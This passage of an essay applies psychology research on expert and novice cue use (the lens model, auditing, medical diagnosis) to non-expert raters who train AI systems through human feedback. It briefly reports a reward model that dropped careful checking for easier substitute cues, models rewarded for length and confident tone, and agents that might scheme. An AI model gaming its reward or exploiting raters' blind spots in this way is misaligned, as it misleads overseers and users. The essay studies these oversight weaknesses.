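# What research on expert cue use implies for non-expert oversight of AI

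## Why it matters which features a rater notices

Companies that build AI systems ask people to compare the systems' answers, then use the comparisons to train and test their models. These raters may know little about the subject of the answers, such as medicine or law. Psychologists have spent decades measuring which information physicians, auditors, weather forecasters and other experts rely on when they judge a case, and how novices differ from them. That research is relevant to rating AI answers because raters can reward only what they notice.

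Suppose someone asks an AI system how much ibuprofen to take for a sore back, and the system produces two answers. The first is five paragraphs long, with headings, an expression of sympathy and an explanation of how inflammation causes pain. It recommends 800 milligrams every four hours, or 4,800 milligrams a day, which is four times the usual daily limit for ibuprofen bought without a prescription. The second is two lines long and recommends 200 to 400 milligrams up to three times a day, and none for anyone who has had a stomach ulcer.

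A layperson and a physician each choose the better of two answers about a drug. The layperson picks the long one because it seems carefully written. The physician checks the dose first, sees that the long answer's figure of 800 is far too high, looks for a contraindication (a condition that makes a drug unsafe for a particular patient), and picks the short one. Both raters read both answers in full, but the layperson didn't know what the 800 implied.

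A *cue* is an observable feature, such as a lab value, a dose or the length of an answer, that a judge can use to infer something not directly visible. The *criterion* is the true state or quality being judged, which here is whether the answer gives correct and safe advice. *Cue validity* is how strongly a cue is associated with the criterion across many cases. If careful writers tend to write more, length has some validity, so the layperson's trust in it may be reasonable even though length is misleading in this case. *Misweighting* means giving a cue more or less influence than its validity warrants.

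*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a test in which language models had to tell truthful reviews from untruthful ones. After post-training, the stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, all of the models classified long, detailed reviews as truthful, although that cue correlated with the truth at only .03 (0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 a perfect one). They did not use first-person pronouns, the most valid single cue, which had a correlation of −.33. Lay raters may behave differently.

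### How a rating changes a model

Ratings usually shape a model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare answers because comparing two is much easier than writing an ideal one. This practice continues. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the workers it engages through data work platforms.

A comparison records only the question, the two answers and which answer the rater preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, then added that political positions change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct but also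 longer and more cautious, and the record does not include the reason.

From many such records, developers train a *reward model*, a model that predicts human ratings. It gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the real ones as well as possible. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences in features between the two answers, as Liu and colleagues point out. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, other things equal, length gets a positive weight. If raters ignore contraindications, naming one gets a weight near zero.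 The calculation does not use the criterion. An engineer can't simply remove a bad feature either, because in practice the features are thousands of numbers from inside a language model (12,288 of them for the largest GPT-3), and none is labelled "length" or "dose".

Next, the AI system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the system from drifting too far from where it started. Under these rules the ideal end point has a simple form:

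new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/τ)

Here τ sets the strength of the penalty, and a small τ means a weak one. If two answers' scores differ by 0.5, raters would choose the better-scoring one about 62 times in 100. With τ at 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the formula multiplies the odds of the system giving that answer rather than the other by about 148. Real training only approximates this ideal, and developers tune the penalty, but a mild preference among raters can still become a near-fixed habit in the system they train. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains on the raters' choices themselves. It rests on the same formulas, so it also passes on the raters' preferences.

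Some preference models come close to treating laypeople as physicians who make more random errors, which cancel out over many ratings. These models give each rater a reliability number, β, which multiplies the gap between the two scores, so a rater with a low β chooses nearly at random and one with a high β follows the underlying quality closely. This describes a distracted rater quite well, but not the layperson in the drug case, who may pick the long answer every time. Averaging a thousand such raters removes the noise and leaves the preference for length. Liu and colleagues also discuss personalised reward models, which can learn different weights for different raters or groups. Someone then has to decide whose weights the system should follow, a question they leave open.

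Hiring only physicians would help, but less than it seems. A physician's vote for the short answer doesn't record the reasons for it, so if the correct answers in a batch also happen to be brief, a reward model can learn to favour brevity. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a reward model that was rewarded only for its final verdict dropped laborious checking and relied on easier substitute cues that earned similar rewards.

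### Three meanings of "what matters"

Ask the physician what matters in an answer about ibuprofen, and the question could mean three things.

One could ask a rater for a *relevance judgment*, a statement of whether a cue bears on the criterion. For example, a physician can say that it matters whether an answer names contraindications before seeing any answer. A layperson might never think of contraindications, but agree at once that they matter when someone else raises them.

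One could ask non-experts for a *cue rating*, a judgment of how far a particular case has a given cue, such as whether an answer names a contraindication or gives the right dose. Some cue ratings are much harder than others. Anyone can count paragraphs, and anyone who knows what a contraindication is can find the answer's warning about ulcers. Judging whether ulcers are the right thing to warn about takes some knowledge of pharmacology, and checking the dose takes a reference book or a physician. So a layperson who knows which cues to look for may still be unable to tell whether an answer has them.

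A question about a cue could also be about its *weight*, meaning how much it should count against the others. Two physicians can agree that dose and clarity both matter, and on how each answer does on both, but still disagree about whether an unclear answer with the right dose is better than a clear one with a dose slightly too low. People's stated weights are also a doubtful guide to what they reward. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that length, formatting and refusal language were associated with ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities they had asked people about.

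Experts and non-experts may differ on which cues are relevant, how to rate each cue, how much weight to give it, or any mixture of these. An *overall judgment*, a single verdict such as a score or a preference between two answers, cannot show which. For example, three laypeople might all vote for the long answer for different reasons. The first does not know that contraindications matter. The second knows this but cannot tell that the dose is wrong. The third suspects that the dose is wrong but likes the explanation too much to care. Their votes look identical in the training data, but they call for different remedies. A checklist would help the first, and a dosing table or a physician's check would help the second. These would do little for the third, whose preference might change only if somebody else fixed the weights in advance.

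The word "relevant" blurs the distinction between whether evidence bears on a question and how heavily to count it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of a human overseer who might have to judge how relevant an experiment is to determining whether a new AI agent is scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). A mistake about the experiment's importance could invalidate any safety assessment that cites it. The paper also cautions that breaking judgments into parts won't necessarily fix oversight, because some parts will themselves be hard and experts will disagree about them. Breaking up a judgment helps only where each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and it remains an open question how often that is true in alignment research (research on making AI systems reliably do what people want).

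### Who raised the question for AI

Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, raised this problem early in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They started from much the same plan, which was to ask people many questions, train a model on the answers, and optimise an AI system against that model. They argued that if people answered every question reliably, the only remaining uncertainties would be in the machine learning. They did not expect people to do so, partly because people can lack domain knowledge. Their example, which is similar to the drug case, is that judging whether an injury counts as malpractice may require detailed knowledge of both medicine and law.

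They also expected advanced systems to give answers that sound plausible but are wrong "in nonobvious ways". A system can do this without intending to deceive. If it learns only from human verdicts, nothing in its training distinguishes the true answer from the one people judge best.

Irving and Askell wanted experiments on human judges, and they tried a few informal ones. Two experts, one of them lying, debated a question in theoretical computer science, and a layperson had to decide which was honest. In one debate, the layperson misunderstood the question and chose the liar. This judge had the wrong criterion in mind before choosing any cues. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge picked the honest expert. A couple of office debates prove very little, and Irving and Askell did not present the transcripts as data. They also did not equate expertise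 with good judging, and noted that expert political forecasters may do worse than non-experts.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has since built on these ideas. The part of its *Cognitive Science* agenda on systematic human error describes a setting where every rater is in roughly the layperson's position. The outputs have a true quality that someone could in theory discover, but the model knows more about the task than the raters whose preferences train it. For instance, a person reading code written by a model may not be able to tell just from reading it whether it will run.

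In its agenda, UK AISI observes that non-experts can judge the trustworthiness of messages from human experts by surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. It asks whether similar signals exist for AI models in expert domains, which amounts to asking whether surface cues have any validity for AI answers. There is reason to doubt that they do. A person who does not know the right dose of a drug will often hesitate visibly, but a model whose raters favoured a confident tone will tend to use that tone whether or not the dose is right. Once every answer sounds confident, the tone carries no information. This is only an argument, but researchers can measure the validity of tone in AI answers.

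*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a workshop of cognitive scientists, asks what human feedback signals measure. It argues that distortions familiar from simpler choices also contaminate the feedback that trains commercial AI systems. For example, an irrelevant extra option can shift a preference between two others, an arbitrary number can pull an estimate towards itself, and people stop searching once they find something good enough. Yet researchers have rarely applied research on these distortions to judgments of open-ended text. A closely related paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, *AI alignment is a human problem*, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision, including "expertise-limited verification", which is closer to the layperson's difficulty. Cognitive science is among the fields in a first round of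 60 grants, from a programme with £27 million in total, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

Findings about physicians and forecasters may not apply to people who rate chatbots, for several reasons. Training adapts an AI system's answers to whatever raters reward, and nothing similar happens when forecasters predict hail. Raters also have to find the cues in running text, whereas a psychologist can give a judge a list of them. And a rater may never learn whether a dose given in an answer was right, while a forecaster knows by evening whether hail fell. To know how far the findings apply, we need evidence about each part of a judgment, and first we need a way to measure which cues a judge uses.

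## Measuring which cues a judge uses

Inferring which cues a judge uses requires many verdicts from the same person. Suppose a rater scores fifty answers about drugs, and the scores rise with length whether or not the stated dose is right. Length is then probably influencing the rater, even if the rater believes otherwise. Psychologists have made such inferences since the 1950s. The framework they use, the lens model, also shows whether a cue predicts the right answer well enough to justify its influence.

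### Two regressions

The lens model comes from research on vision. The psychologist Egon Brunswik studied how people judge an object's size or distance from imperfect cues, such as the size of its image on the retina. He pictured the cues spreading out from the object and converging on the person's judgment, like light passing through a lens. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, credit the original picture to his colleague Fritz Heider, who did not try to quantify it. Brunswik did try, and he insisted on studying both how the cues relate to the object and how they relate to the judgment.

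Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, was the first to use the model outside perception. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe a study he reported in 1955. Ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from the Rorschach inkblot test, and a standard IQ test supplied the criterion. Hammond analyzed the results with regression, which finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of cues as close as possible to some outcome. He regressed the patients' IQ scores on the four most valid Rorschach cues, then regressed each clinician's estimates separately on the same four cues.

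The weights from the IQ scores measure how useful each cue is for predicting IQ. The weights from a clinician's estimates, called *captured weights*, measure how much each cue influences that person's judgments, and are estimated statistically from many cases. Hammond compared the two and found that some clinicians were using invalid cues while others neglected valid ones, which their accuracy alone would not have revealed.

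He also checked that a weighted sum was a fair description of how the clinicians made their estimates. He fitted each clinician's weights on 39 patients and used them to predict the same clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between prediction and estimate was 0.85. The median correlation between the estimates and the IQ scores was only 0.47, but the best possible weighted sum of the four cues reached only 0.48. When the clinicians could also read a record of what the patients had said during the test, their correlation with the IQ scores rose to 0.64. Lack of information had limited their accuracy more than poor use of the cues had.

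Later studies use much the same method. In one by Dhami and Ayton, 81 British judges read 41 invented bail cases that varied on nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offence and the strength of the defendant's ties to the community. Seven of the cases were repeats, which showed how consistently each judge decided the same case. The researchers left out another seven cases when they fitted each judge's weights, then tested whether the weights predicted the judge's decisions on those seven.

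The bail study had no criterion because its defendants were invented and could not abscond. Most studies in this tradition lack one, often with good reason, because the outcome may lie years ahead or there may be no definite right answer. Such studies can show which cues a judge uses, but not whether the judge is right to use them. Fitting the simple reward model from the previous section likewise estimates the raters' weights without checking them against a criterion.

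To detect misweighting, someone has to establish the quality of a sample of answers independently, for instance by checking every dose against a reference book. Some researchers have instead used an expert's verdict as the criterion, so achievement measures agreement with that expert, even where the expert is wrong.

### The lens model equation

In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues published an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into parts. The psychologist Ledyard Tucker simplified it the same year into the form that researchers now use:

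achievement = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

*Achievement* is the correlation between the judgments and the criterion. Re is the predictability of the task, meaning how closely the best weighted sum of the cues tracks the criterion. It is the same for every judge who sees the same cases. Rs is *consistency*, meaning how closely a judge's verdicts follow the judge's own rule, which is the weighted sum that best describes them. G is *matching*, the correlation between the predictions of the model of the judge and those of the model of the criterion. Dhami and Mumpower call Rs "cognitive control" and G "knowledge". C is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge picks up something real that both weighted sums miss, such as a cue the analyst did not list.

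The equation is an identity that holds for any set of judgments, so no experiment could refute it. Regression splits the criterion into a part predicted by the weighted sum of cues and a remainder that is uncorrelated with every cue, and it splits the judgments in the same way. On a standardised scale, the predicted part and the remainder have standard deviations of Re and √(1−Re²) for the criterion, and Rs and √(1−Rs²) for the judgments. A predicted part cannot correlate with a remainder, so the judge's accuracy has only two sources, the correlation between the two predicted parts (G) and the correlation between the two remainders (C). Each correlation is multiplied by the standard deviations of the two parts it relates.

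Hammond and his colleagues first applied the equation to a study by Grebstein, in which clinicians at three levels of sophistication predicted 30 patients' IQ scores from ten Rorschach cues. Grebstein had concluded that performance did not improve with experience. In the reanalysis, the three groups were about equal in consistency and in C, but the more sophisticated clinicians had better matching. With only 15 judges, the study may have been too small to detect the gain in accuracy that better matching should bring.

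### The drug case in numbers

The drug case, with invented numbers, shows how the parts fit together. Suppose three cues are measured in a large collection of answers: how close the dose is to correct, whether the answer names the right contraindication, and how long the answer is. Each cue is standardised to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the cues are uncorrelated with each other, and C is 0. The true quality of an answer depends on the dose with a weight of 0.7 and on the contraindication with a weight of 0.5, but not on length. The rest of its quality is unrelated to these cues.

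A physician's captured weights for dose, contraindication and length are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. A layperson's are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Because the cues are uncorrelated, predictability and consistency are just the square roots of the summed squares of the weights:

Re = √(0.7² + 0.5² + 0²) = 0.86

Rs for the physician = √(0.6² + 0.5² + 0.1²) = 0.79

Rs for the layperson = √(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.7²) = 0.73

To calculate the matching, G, we multiply each of the judge's weights by the true weight of the same cue, add up the products, and divide by Re × Rs. The physician's products add up to 0.67 (0.42 + 0.25 + 0), so G is 0.99. The layperson's add up to 0.19 (0.14 + 0.05 + 0), so G is 0.30. Each judge's achievement is G × Re × Rs.

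| | Physician | Layperson |
|---|---|---|
| Matching (G) | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Predictability (Re) | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Consistency (Rs) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Achievement of one rater | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Achievement of the average of 10 raters | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Achievement of the average of very many raters | 0.85 | 0.26 |

The layperson is nearly as consistent as the physician but far less accurate, almost entirely because the layperson's cue weights match the true weights less closely. Adopting the true weights with the same consistency would raise the layperson's achievement from 0.19 to 0.63, while perfect consistency with the old weights would raise it only to 0.26.

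The last two rows assume that all the physicians share one rule, that all the laypeople share another, and that each person's lapses are independent of everyone else's. Averaging many raters then cancels the lapses, so consistency approaches 1 and achievement approaches G × Re. Averaging doesn't remove the misweighting that laypeople share, so the average of a very large number of laypeople is still much less accurate than one physician. If half the laypeople liked long answers and the other half disliked them just as much, averaging would remove that error too. It is therefore important to measure how far laypeople's mistakes about AI answers run in the same direction.

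Agreement between raters doesn't reveal the problem either. In this example, two physicians would agree at a correlation of 0.62 and two laypeople at 0.54, so anyone who judged ratings by agreement would think the two groups about equally good. (The same equation splits up agreement instead of accuracy when a second judge replaces the criterion.) *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models the correlation between judges as a function of the judges' weights and reliability, the number of cues, and the correlations among the cues. The correlations among the cues turned out to be central. When cues are correlated, judges who use different ones still tend to agree.

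### What the meta-analyses found

Real judges have, on average, been much closer to the physician than to the layperson. Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) collected lens model results from 78 papers, covering 259 task environments (roughly, one group of people judging one kind of case) and almost 320,000 judgments. Achievement averaged 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79, while C averaged only 0.05. These figures come from a working paper. The published version (2008) covers a somewhat different set of 249 environments from 86 papers, and Dhami and Mumpower report its mean achievement as 0.56.

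Karelaia and Hogarth also estimated how accurate a model of each judge would be if it applied the judge's own cue weights consistently. The estimate was 0.64, against 0.55 for the judges themselves. A formula that copies a person's rule, including any misweighting, tends to be more accurate than the person because it applies the rule the same way every time. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, likewise found that models of judges were more accurate than the judges, with no clear sign that the advantage depended on the field or on the judge's expertise.

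Mean matching was 0.88 with two or three cues but 0.71 with more than three. A chatbot's answer has far more than three features that a rater might notice, so the overall mean for matching is less reassuring than it looks. Matching was also lower where a few cues should dominate. Karelaia and Hogarth separately analyzed tasks in which each cue's true weight exceeds the sum of all the smaller ones, as in the drug case, where dose outweighs everything else. Mean achievement in those tasks was 0.51, compared with 0.66 in tasks where all the cues deserved equal weight. People seem to do best when they should weigh all the cues about equally.

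Raters of AI answers have to find the cues in running text, and judges seem to do better when they work out cues themselves, at least on complicated tasks. Among environments with more than three cues, mean achievement was 0.62 where judges had to work out the cue values and 0.46 where the experimenter supplied them. Judges who worked out the values were less consistent but matched the criterion better. The comparison is weak, because judges worked out the values in only 27 of these environments and the tasks differed in other ways. We can also infer little from it about cues that a judge cannot interpret at all, such as the 800 milligrams for a layperson.

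#### Expertise

Experts in the working paper were no more accurate than novices. Their mean achievement was 0.49, not significantly different from the novices' 0.56. Their matching was significantly worse, at 0.68 against 0.83. But the experts' tasks were also less predictable, and their mean C was 0.17 against the novices' 0.03. Once Karelaia and Hogarth adjusted for both, the difference in matching disappeared and neither group had an advantage in achievement, but experts still applied their rules more consistently.

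This result weakens the case for expecting physicians to rate drug answers better than laypeople, though perhaps less than it first appears. The analysis classed people as novices by how they started out. Many of them took part in learning experiments, and Karelaia and Hogarth used their results from the last block of trials, after practice that averaged about a hundred trials. So the comparison is often between experts and people who have just trained on the same task, and the adjustment did not account for that. In most environments, the experimenter also chose the cues and supplied their values. A physician's main advantage over a layperson in rating drug answers is knowing to look at the dose and knowing what it implies, and a study that gives everyone the relevant cues already measured removes much of that advantage.

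In 2013, Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann published a later meta-analysis, *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, which excluded learning experiments. It kept only studies in which judges received no feedback, because business managers and physicians often get little. That left 31 studies with 49 tasks. They also corrected for measurement error, because an unreliable criterion, such as an unreliable IQ test, makes even a perfect judge seem to fall short. The correction raised mean achievement from 0.39 to 0.45. Experts and students again performed about equally well overall, but not within fields.

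| Field | Achievement of experts | Achievement of students |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.53 | no studies |
| Business | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Education | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Psychology | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Other fields | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| All fields | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Students and experts judged different things, so their scores don't show that students understand business better than managers do. The business students forecast sales and share prices, and did very well in two of the three studies. The professionals' tasks included predicting the returns on securities and which life insurance salesmen would succeed, and their achievement on both was close to 0.1. In psychology, the experts mostly tried to predict violence by inmates and psychiatric patients, while most of the students judged such things as a stranger's intelligence or how well two people were getting on.

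Some of the averages are also fragile. The students' 0.55 in education depends on a reliability estimate of 0.09, and with 0.90 instead, the average falls to 0.36. The experts' 0.68 in other fields comes from only nine people, seven who judged the chance of hail and two who each did the same four forecasting tasks. Only one of the 31 studies gave experts and students the same tasks, and it had two of each, all forecasting the weather. None of the studies in medicine, the field of the drug case, included non-experts. So these studies give no good reason to believe that expertise is useless for weighing cues, but they also don't show the large advantage most people would expect.

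#### Feedback

Karelaia and Hogarth compared three kinds of feedback in the learning experiments. Outcome feedback gives people the right answer after each judgment, cognitive feedback shows them what weights they have been using, and task information shows them how the cues relate to the criterion. Task information worked best. People who received it improved by 0.35 on G × Rs, the part of accuracy that depends on the judge, compared with 0.28 for people who practiced without feedback. After adjustment for the groups' different starting levels and other features of the tasks, task information added about 0.1.

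Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that outcome feedback or cognitive feedback helped, and task information had no significant effect on achievement itself after the adjustment. Outcome feedback may not help because, when cues are imperfect, a good rule sometimes gives the wrong answer and a bad rule the right one, so a single outcome is a poor guide to whether a judge should change the weights they give to cues.

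### Limits of captured weights

Everything so far depends on the captured weights accurately describing how the judge uses cues. The drug example made this easy by assuming uncorrelated cues. In real answers, cues can correlate because a careful writer may get the dose right, name the contraindication and also write at greater length. Suppose that every pair of cues correlates at 0.5, and that the physician, the layperson and the truth keep their weights in the same proportions as before. The layperson's matching then rises from 0.30 to 0.76, and at a correlation of 0.8 it reaches 0.92. The layperson has learned nothing about drugs, but preferring long answers in such a collection is nearly as good as preferring correct ones, because the long answers tend to be the correct ones.

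According to Dhami and Mumpower, Karelaia and Hogarth make the same point in general terms, that a judge can have high matching without the right weights if the cues are strongly correlated. A high G on current answers therefore doesn't guarantee a high G on later ones, especially if the raters' choices train the system to write longer answers whether or not they are better. Correlated cues also make the weights hard to estimate. If correct answers are nearly always long, many pairs of weights for dose and length will fit a rater's verdicts about equally well.

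A weighted sum may also be the wrong description of how a judge decides. Suppose a physician fails any answer with a dangerous dose and otherwise goes by clarity. Clarity then matters a great deal among the safe answers and not at all among the dangerous ones, but a regression will give it a single middling weight that fits neither group. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues note that when cues combine in some way other than simple addition, the importance of a single cue can be difficult or impossible to assess. Low consistency is also ambiguous, since the physician may be careless or may be following a strict rule that no weighted sum can express. Repeated cases, like the seven in the bail study, help to tell these apart, because only a careless judge will contradict earlier verdicts.

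Hammond came to think he had relied too much on regression, and wrote that the lens model did not require it. Other researchers have since successfully described some judges' decisions with much simpler rules, in which a decision may rest on a single cue. Brunswik thought people substitute one cue for another as circumstances require, for instance when the usual cue is missing. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that one fixed set of weights per person cannot capture this substitution.

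The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of model. Psychologists often vary each cue independently because this makes the weights easy to estimate. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) sets out Brunswik's objection that such designs break up the natural correlations among cues and can produce combinations that never occur in the world. He wanted researchers to sample cases as carefully as they sample people. In one of his own studies, an experimenter followed a student for four weeks, stopped her at random moments, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Few researchers have gone to such trouble. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, cues were completely uncorrelated in 62% of the laboratory tasks with a recorded level of correlation, and in none of the field studies.

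Anyone who wants to capture the weights that raters of AI answers give to different cues faces the same choice. One option is to take a good medical answer, change only the dose, and see whether the rater's score moves. This isolates the influence of the dose, but it may present raters with otherwise excellent answers containing dangerous doses, which a real system seldom produces. A random sample of real answers avoids that problem, but if hardly any of them contain a wrong dose, the dose will have hardly any captured weight, even for a physician who would reject every overdose on sight. Summarising accuracy as a correlation is also a problem because, as Karelaia and Hogarth observe, it in effect penalises errors in either direction alike, even though approving an overdose is much worse than marking down a sound answer.

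Finally, the analyst may leave a cue out. Suppose nobody in the drug example had recorded whether an answer names the contraindication. The physician's achievement is still 0.67, but the two regressions now account for only 0.42 of it, and the remaining 0.25 shows up as a C of 0.44. That is at least a sign that something is missing. The problem is worse when the missing cue is correlated with a listed one. If laypeople respond to a confident tone, and confident answers tend to be long, a regression that includes length but not tone will attribute tone's influence to length. Someone might then train raters to ignore length when the problem is their response to tone.

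The higher mean C among experts suggests that researchers' lists often omit cues that experts use, though C would also be higher if experts combined the listed cues in a way the models do not capture. Because the researcher chooses the list, a study that gives everyone the same cues cannot show whether a layperson would have thought to check the dose.

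## How experts and novices pick out relevant cues

To find out whether someone would think to check a dose, researchers have to let people choose what to look at, or mix useless cues in with useful ones. Research on judgment offers little evidence that experts use more information than novices. A handful of cues is usually enough to describe the judgments of either group, and Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, found no clear consensus on whether experts use more cues.

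Shanteau (1992), in *How much information does an expert use?*, argued that experts and novices should be compared on the relevance of the cues they use, not the number. Both may rely on three cues, but the expert's three are more likely to be relevant. He drew on research with livestock judges, personnel selectors, nurses, trainee soil judges and auditors.

The livestock research by Phelps and Shanteau (1978) also shows how counting cues can mislead. Experienced judges rated the breeding quality of pigs. Nearly all of the traits affected their ratings when they read descriptions in which 11 traits varied independently, but only a few seemed to matter when they looked at photographs of real pigs. Good traits tend to occur together in real animals, so a regression can credit one trait with the influence of several. A count also misses how cues combine. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, Slovic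 (1968) found that when two stockbrokers rated stocks on 11 factors, the effect of one factor often depended on the level of another.

### One dominant cue

The best-known evidence for Shanteau's view comes from auditing. Ettenson, Shanteau and Krogstad (1987) asked audit partners, audit seniors and students to judge materiality, which is roughly whether an item would matter to someone relying on a company's accounts. The partners came from large accounting firms and had at least eight years of experience. The seniors had at least two years, and the students had taken one or two auditing courses. Each invented case gave values for eight cues, including the item's effect on net income.

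Lebsack (2001) reports in *The effects of expertise and information relevance on information search strategy*, a thesis that reviews much of this research, that about three cues had a significant influence in every group. But net income accounted for 76% of the variance in the partners' ratings and 65% in the seniors', while no single cue accounted for most of the variance in the students' ratings. The professionals were also more consistent than the students and agreed more with one another.

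The partners' agreement follows almost automatically from their shared reliance on net income. If net income accounts for 76% of the variance in a partner's ratings, it correlates with them at 0.87, the square root of 0.76. Two such partners' ratings will correlate at about 0.76 (0.87 × 0.87) even if nothing else in them is related, so the agreement adds little to the finding about net income.

The study also fits Shanteau's argument imperfectly. Net income had a significant influence on eight of the 11 students, so most of them had picked out the right cue, though they didn't let it dominate. Because everyone received the same eight cues, the study mainly shows how people weighted them. It doesn't show whether the students would have asked about net income if nobody had mentioned it.

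### What people choose to look at

Brucks (1985) came closer to testing that. People choosing an imaginary sewing machine had to think of their own questions, with no list of features to prompt them. When the machine was for complicated work, people who knew a lot about sewing machines asked for more information than people who knew little, asked about more features, and asked fewer questions that Brucks had classed as inappropriate.

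Experts usually look at less information than novices when it is already in front of them. In another study that Lebsack reviews, Johnson (1988) had two physicians and two undergraduates think aloud while reading applications for hospital posts. The applications typically ran to at least 13 pages. The physicians looked at 64 pieces of information per applicant and took about eight minutes, while the undergraduates looked at 127 and took 15. The undergraduates read 13% of the information in the applicants' transcripts, compared with the physicians' 3%. The physicians seemed to know that medical schools graded pass or fail, which made the grades nearly useless for comparing applicants.

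These results are compatible, since someone who knows the subject can think of questions a novice would miss and also skip pages a novice feels obliged to read. An answer about ibuprofen may omit the contraindications and surround the dose with harmless explanation, and a layperson may neither notice the omission nor know which parts to skip.

Lebsack tested the second problem directly by asking 40 human resources professionals and 40 students to each choose among six candidates for a museum curator job. They used a board that hid information about eight attributes until they asked for it. When some attributes were irrelevant, the professionals looked at less information than the students did. The students searched about as much whether or not irrelevant attributes were present.

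Novices often go by features that are easy to recognise. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems by how similar the solutions were. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs. The doctoral students grouped them by physical principle, such as the conservation of energy, even where the text did not mention the principle. The two groups shared only five of the 20 categories. Someone who does not know the physics cannot find an unstated principle by reading the problem more carefully.

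Kuusela and Spence (1998) found something similar when 54 Finnish business students and business people chose a life insurance policy. Novices mostly ruled policies out for surface reasons, such as the company's name or image, which made up 81% of the reasons they gave. People who knew more about insurance cited things like operating costs. The 81% figure is based on few remarks, since participants gave fewer than two reasons each on average for ruling policies out.

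#### Physicians at the bedside

McCormack, Wiggins and colleagues (2014), in *Expert and competent non-expert visual cues during simulated diagnosis in intensive care*, tracked physicians' eyes as they assessed a mannequin of a baby in respiratory distress while a nurse described the baby's condition from a script. The experts were senior specialists, and the non-experts were trainees with nearly five years of intensive care experience on average. Some recordings failed, leaving five experts and nine trainees.

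| Average looking time in the first 90 seconds | Experts | Trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Baby's head and face | 11.4 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Nurse | 0.4 seconds | 8.4 seconds |

Each physician saw one scenario in which the baby coughed and one in which it had a seizure. The baby's level of consciousness, which shows in the face, mattered more in the seizure scenario. The experts looked at the face longer in that scenario, while the trainees' behaviour hardly changed.

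But people can use a cue without looking at it. The two specialists who wrote the scenarios intended the nurse's account to be the important information in the coughing case, yet the experts barely glanced at the nurse. McCormack and colleagues suggest that the experts listened to the nurse while watching the baby. The trainees' attention to the nurse may also have been sensible, because a physician who can't tell much from a baby's face can still learn from someone who has been caring for the baby. The researchers reported no measure of diagnostic accuracy, so their results don't show which group used its time better.

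Coughlin and Patel (1987) measured accuracy using written cases. According to Lebsack, novices built their diagnoses around dramatic details that were not critical. Experts were more accurate than novices on a case of endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, when the case had its normal structure. When the researchers presented it in an unusual form, the experts' advantage was no longer significant.

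Researchers found the same in chess, where masters remember a board from a real game far better than weaker players do, but not a board with the pieces placed at random. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that masters learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. On this account, experts notice relevant cues quickly because they have met similar cases and know what tends to cause what. An AI system's answers may look like competent human work but fail in ways that competent humans rarely do, which may give experts less to recognise.

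Telling people which cues are present may help novices and hinder experts. In a study that Larrick and Feiler describe, physicians diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, from lists of visible features, or from a list followed by the photograph. Every listed feature was present, but only some were relevant to the diagnosis. Residents, the least experienced group, did better when they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family practitioners and dermatologists did worse with the list, whether or not the photograph followed it. They already had a routine for examining skin, and the list may have drawn their attention to features they would normally ignore.

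### Why irrelevant information changes judgments

Even people who notice the right cue may respond to it less strongly when irrelevant facts accompany it, which psychologists call the *dilution effect*. Suppose an auditor believes that 20% of companies like a particular client commit fraud, then learns a fact about the client that is six times as common among fraudulent companies as among honest ones. The odds of fraud rise from 1:4 to 6:4, so the probability becomes 60%. Next the auditor learns that the client's finance director plays golf. If we assume that this is equally common in both groups, the probability should stay at 60%. An auditor who averages what the two facts suggest on their own, 60% and 20%, will arrive at 40%.

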